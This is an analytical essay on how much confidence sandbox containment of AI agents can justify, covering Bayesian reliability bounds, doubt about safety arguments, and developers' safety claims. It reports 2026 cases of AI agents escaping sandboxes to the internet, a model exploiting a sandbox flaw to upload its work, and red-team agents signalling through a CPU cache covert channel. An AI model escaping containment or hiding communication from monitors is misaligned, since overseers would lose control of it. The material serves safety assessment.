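An observer who already has good reasons to trust the software can draw a stronger conclusion from the same test. In a simple version of the calculation, prior belief counts as b extra hours without failure. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the chance of t more such hours is (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). For a 1,000-hour test to give an even chance of a million more hours without failure, b must be 999,000. Nearly all of the observer's confidence therefore comes from what they believed before the test.

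The developers' track record can't justify very high confidence in a sandbox. If a team has built ten sandboxes that all met a very strict standard, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11/12, or 92%. Simplicity and proof are better grounds for confidence. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem yet. The clean record of CompCert's verified core suggests that some now exist. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof applies to a formal description, not to the product in the real world. Fonseca and colleagues later found most of the bugs in verified systems where the two differed.

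Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues later developed **conservative Bayesian** methods, which ask the owner for less. The owner might state only π, the chance that the attacker has no way out at all. If there is a way out, the calculation assumes whichever chance of escape per attempt, p, would make the clean record most misleading. After n clean tests, the chance of at least one escape in the next m attempts is at most the largest value that

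(1 − π)(1 − p)ⁿ[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] / [π + (1 − π)(1 − p)ⁿ]

can take for any p. The top line is the chance that a way out exists, all the tests miss it and a later attempt finds it. The bottom line is the chance of a clean record.

| Belief before testing that there is no way out | Risk with as many tests as later attempts | Risk with ten times as many tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (Littlewood and Strigini's formula) | 50% | 9% |
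| 50% | At most 17% | At most 2.6% |
| 90% | At most 2.6% | At most 0.4% |
| 99% | At most 0.25% | At most 0.04% |

A moderate belief supported by good evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed. But the table applies only if later attackers are no better than the testers.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that good engineering practice and proofs of correctness are evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate. This matters for sandboxes because one with no way out holds against every attacker, including those more skilled than its testers.

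Suppose a sandbox has a 10% chance of having a way out. If one exists, the owner's test model would find it 60% of the time, and a better attacker would always find it. If the test model finds nothing, the chance that a way out exists falls to 0.04/0.94, or 4.3%, which is also the better attacker's chance of escaping. Running the test again won't help much if the model keeps missing the same kinds of flaw. A proof that lowers the initial 10% would help against any attacker.

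Owners can also claim less. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that some systems could enter service with looser requirements, so that people openly decide how much risk to accept instead of claiming more than the evidence supports. What anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and they set no fixed limit. A claim for one month needs far less support than a claim for ten years, and it can expire early if the owner changes the kernel or a stronger AI model appears.

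### Doubt about the argument itself

The calculations above are correct only if the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Let X be the event that people fear and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

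A safety report normally gives only the probability of a catastrophe assuming that its argument is sound. For example, a report might put that probability at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the true risk is just over one in a million.

Now take a sandbox with a claimed risk of escape of 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 20% chance of escape if it is:

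0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0041, or about 1 in 240.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the owner did enough testing to lower the claimed risk to 1 in a million, the total risk would fall only to 1 in 250.

The 20% is so high because an attacker looks for mistakes, such as a forgotten connection, and uses them. An astronomer's mistake, by contrast, doesn't make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. Replacing the 20% with the one in a thousand from the original example would lower the sandbox's risk to about 1 in 8,500.

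According to Ord and colleagues, a mistake in the argument is more likely to understate the risk than overstate it when the claimed risk is already tiny, because almost any other value is higher.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible mistakes in an argument into those in its theory, its model and its calculation. For a sandbox, the theory might be that a program can learn only what the processor's rules allow, which Spectre disproved. The model might leave out a connection between the sandbox and the rest of the system, and the calculation might contain a slip or rely on a test program that failed to record escapes. If the theory, model and calculation have independent chances of 99.8%, 98.5% and 99.7% of being right, the whole argument has about a 98% chance of being sound.

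The real figure is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses a range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 for the chance that the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is wrong. With that range, the sandbox's risk would be between about 1 in 480 and 1 in 50.

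Arguments about sandboxes may fail more than 2% of the time. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 the testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations and OpenAI's package proxy are similar cases from the same year. These failures don't give a rate, because nobody has published how many claims of containment were true, but 2% looks optimistic for a complicated network that only its owner has reviewed.

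A second, independent argument helps much more than further work on the first. If two arguments each have a 2% chance of being wrong and fail independently, both are wrong only 0.04% of the time, and the risk falls from 1 in 240 to about 1 in 5,600. Two arguments that rely on the same list of connections won't reduce the risk this much, because an error in the list could make both wrong.

### What developers and institutes have claimed

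*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do it. The UK's AISI has since helped write worked examples. One, from January 2025, sketches an argument that a hypothetical AI agent used inside a company won't leak sensitive data, with a red-team exercise as its main evidence. Such sketches are meant to show how to build a case, not to establish that any actual sandbox is secure.

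When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it stated unusually clearly which attackers its protections for the model's weights should stop. The claim covered most attackers, roughly up to the crime syndicates on RAND's scale, but excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. As evidence, Anthropic described some of its more than 100 security controls, including limits on outbound bandwidth, but outsiders couldn't check whether the protections met the claim.

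OpenAI changed its claims considerably over the second half of 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described more urgent work on containment. On 20 September, another agent reached a public chatbot through a DNS service that forwarded its lookups, and the company paused training. Eight days later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

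The guidelines covered only that kind of training, not the models' later use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For containment, they recommended using models from the training runs to attack the sandbox, its surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could contact.

OpenAI reported the results of such attacks on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The attacking agents had source code, configuration details and descriptions of possible weaknesses, and used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In some tests they started with full control of the host, as if the inner barriers had already failed.

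The agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. In separate virtual machines with no network link, they also exchanged test secrets by changing how quickly the processor's cache responded. OpenAI had asked them to communicate, and in most of these tests it suggested the channel or gave them a protocol.

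OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and concluded that its agents had found ways onto the internet, but none that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitoring, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A route that is difficult to use could still exist, as could an easy one that sets off an alarm. OpenAI's stated requirement was much stronger. It "must always be able to prevent" a frontier model from gaining unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. The published evidence supports OpenAI's cautious conclusion far better than it supports a claim that this requirement has been met.

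This is still some of the best evidence any developer has offered, because OpenAI gave the attackers advantages and reported that they succeeded. But OpenAI ran the tests on copies of its infrastructure, which may differ from the original, and judged the results itself. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that had found other flaws in OpenAI's systems, hadn't verified the fixes to those flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the repaired system can't have had a long record without a breach by then.

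OpenAI's new training environment gives models stored web pages instead of the live internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the environment isn't air-gapped, because OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. In November, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

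### Lasting barrier or delay?

Some engineers think isolation can justify a strong claim of containment if the interface is small enough. Eric Brandwine of Amazon said after the Hugging Face incident that security boundaries must be in the infrastructure, outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't override them (SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*). The argument is most convincing when the interface is extremely small. Suppose a separate computer can send out only single numbers from 0 to 255, and the receiving program handles each number without remembering earlier ones. The owner can test all 256 messages in a moment. Even a more skilled attacker then has nothing left to try at that interface, and the claim depends only on the hardware and the absence of any other connection.

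If messages are two bytes long, the owner can still easily test all 65,536 of them. Testing every eight-byte message would take centuries, so the owner needs a proof instead. Most useful agents have to exchange whole projects, documents or software packages, and restricting them to such a small interface would prevent much of their work.

Others would say that isolation only delays an attacker who is more skilled than the testers. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that tried to upload its work to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and took an hour to find a vulnerability in the sandbox meant to stop it. Earlier models had given up on the upload. An owner who had tested the sandbox only with those models would have seen no breaches until the new one arrived.

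The formula t₀/(t₀ + t) gives a rough idea of how long a sandbox might delay attackers. It estimates the chance that a sandbox that has withstood t₀ hours of attack will withstand another t hours. If agents have attacked a sandbox for 10,000 hours in total without escaping, it has an even chance of withstanding another 10,000. A thousand agents working at once would complete those 10,000 hours of attack in ten hours, or the equivalent in one hour if each were ten times as effective as the test agents.

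A delay that short helps only if the owner reacts quickly. When AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI's models in July, AISI contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

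It is difficult to judge how well small virtual machines contain an attacker, because a large amount of code sits behind their narrow interface. According to The Stack, OpenAI adopted them on the grounds that they make an exploit chain much harder, though not impossible. The flaws behind Januscape and PwnEscape each went unreported in such code for more than a decade. Until somebody proves that code correct, an owner facing an attacker more skilled than the testers should plan for the virtual machine to delay the attacker rather than stop them.
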